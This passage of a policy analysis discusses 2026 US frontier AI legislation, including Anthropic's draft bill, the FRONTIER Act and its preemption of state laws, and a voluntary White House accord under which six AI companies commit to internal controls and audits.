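The draft would be hard to update. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act's one-way update power also matters more because the act would override much of the same state legislation, so California could not fill the gap by lowering its own threshold.

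Neither bill had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors and no roll-call votes by late August. In October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, still called it the main AI safety bill before Congress. By then, Anthropic had promised to rewrite its draft's wording on state laws, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft since. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft, although Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from it.

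The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no trigger. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves".

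A list of names is easy to understand, and applying it doesn't require counting operations or running a test. It stays accurate only if somebody keeps adding and removing companies. The list already differs from both possible targets. It includes the four American developers that had passed GPT-5.2's level by May, but not Amazon, Moonshot or Z.ai, which had passed it by December. It also includes Nvidia, although Nvidia's main business is selling chips.

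When the companies signed the Accord, the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding. On 3 December it said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the administration makes those standards binding, it will have to replace the list with a definition or explain why a company that did not sign should be exempt.
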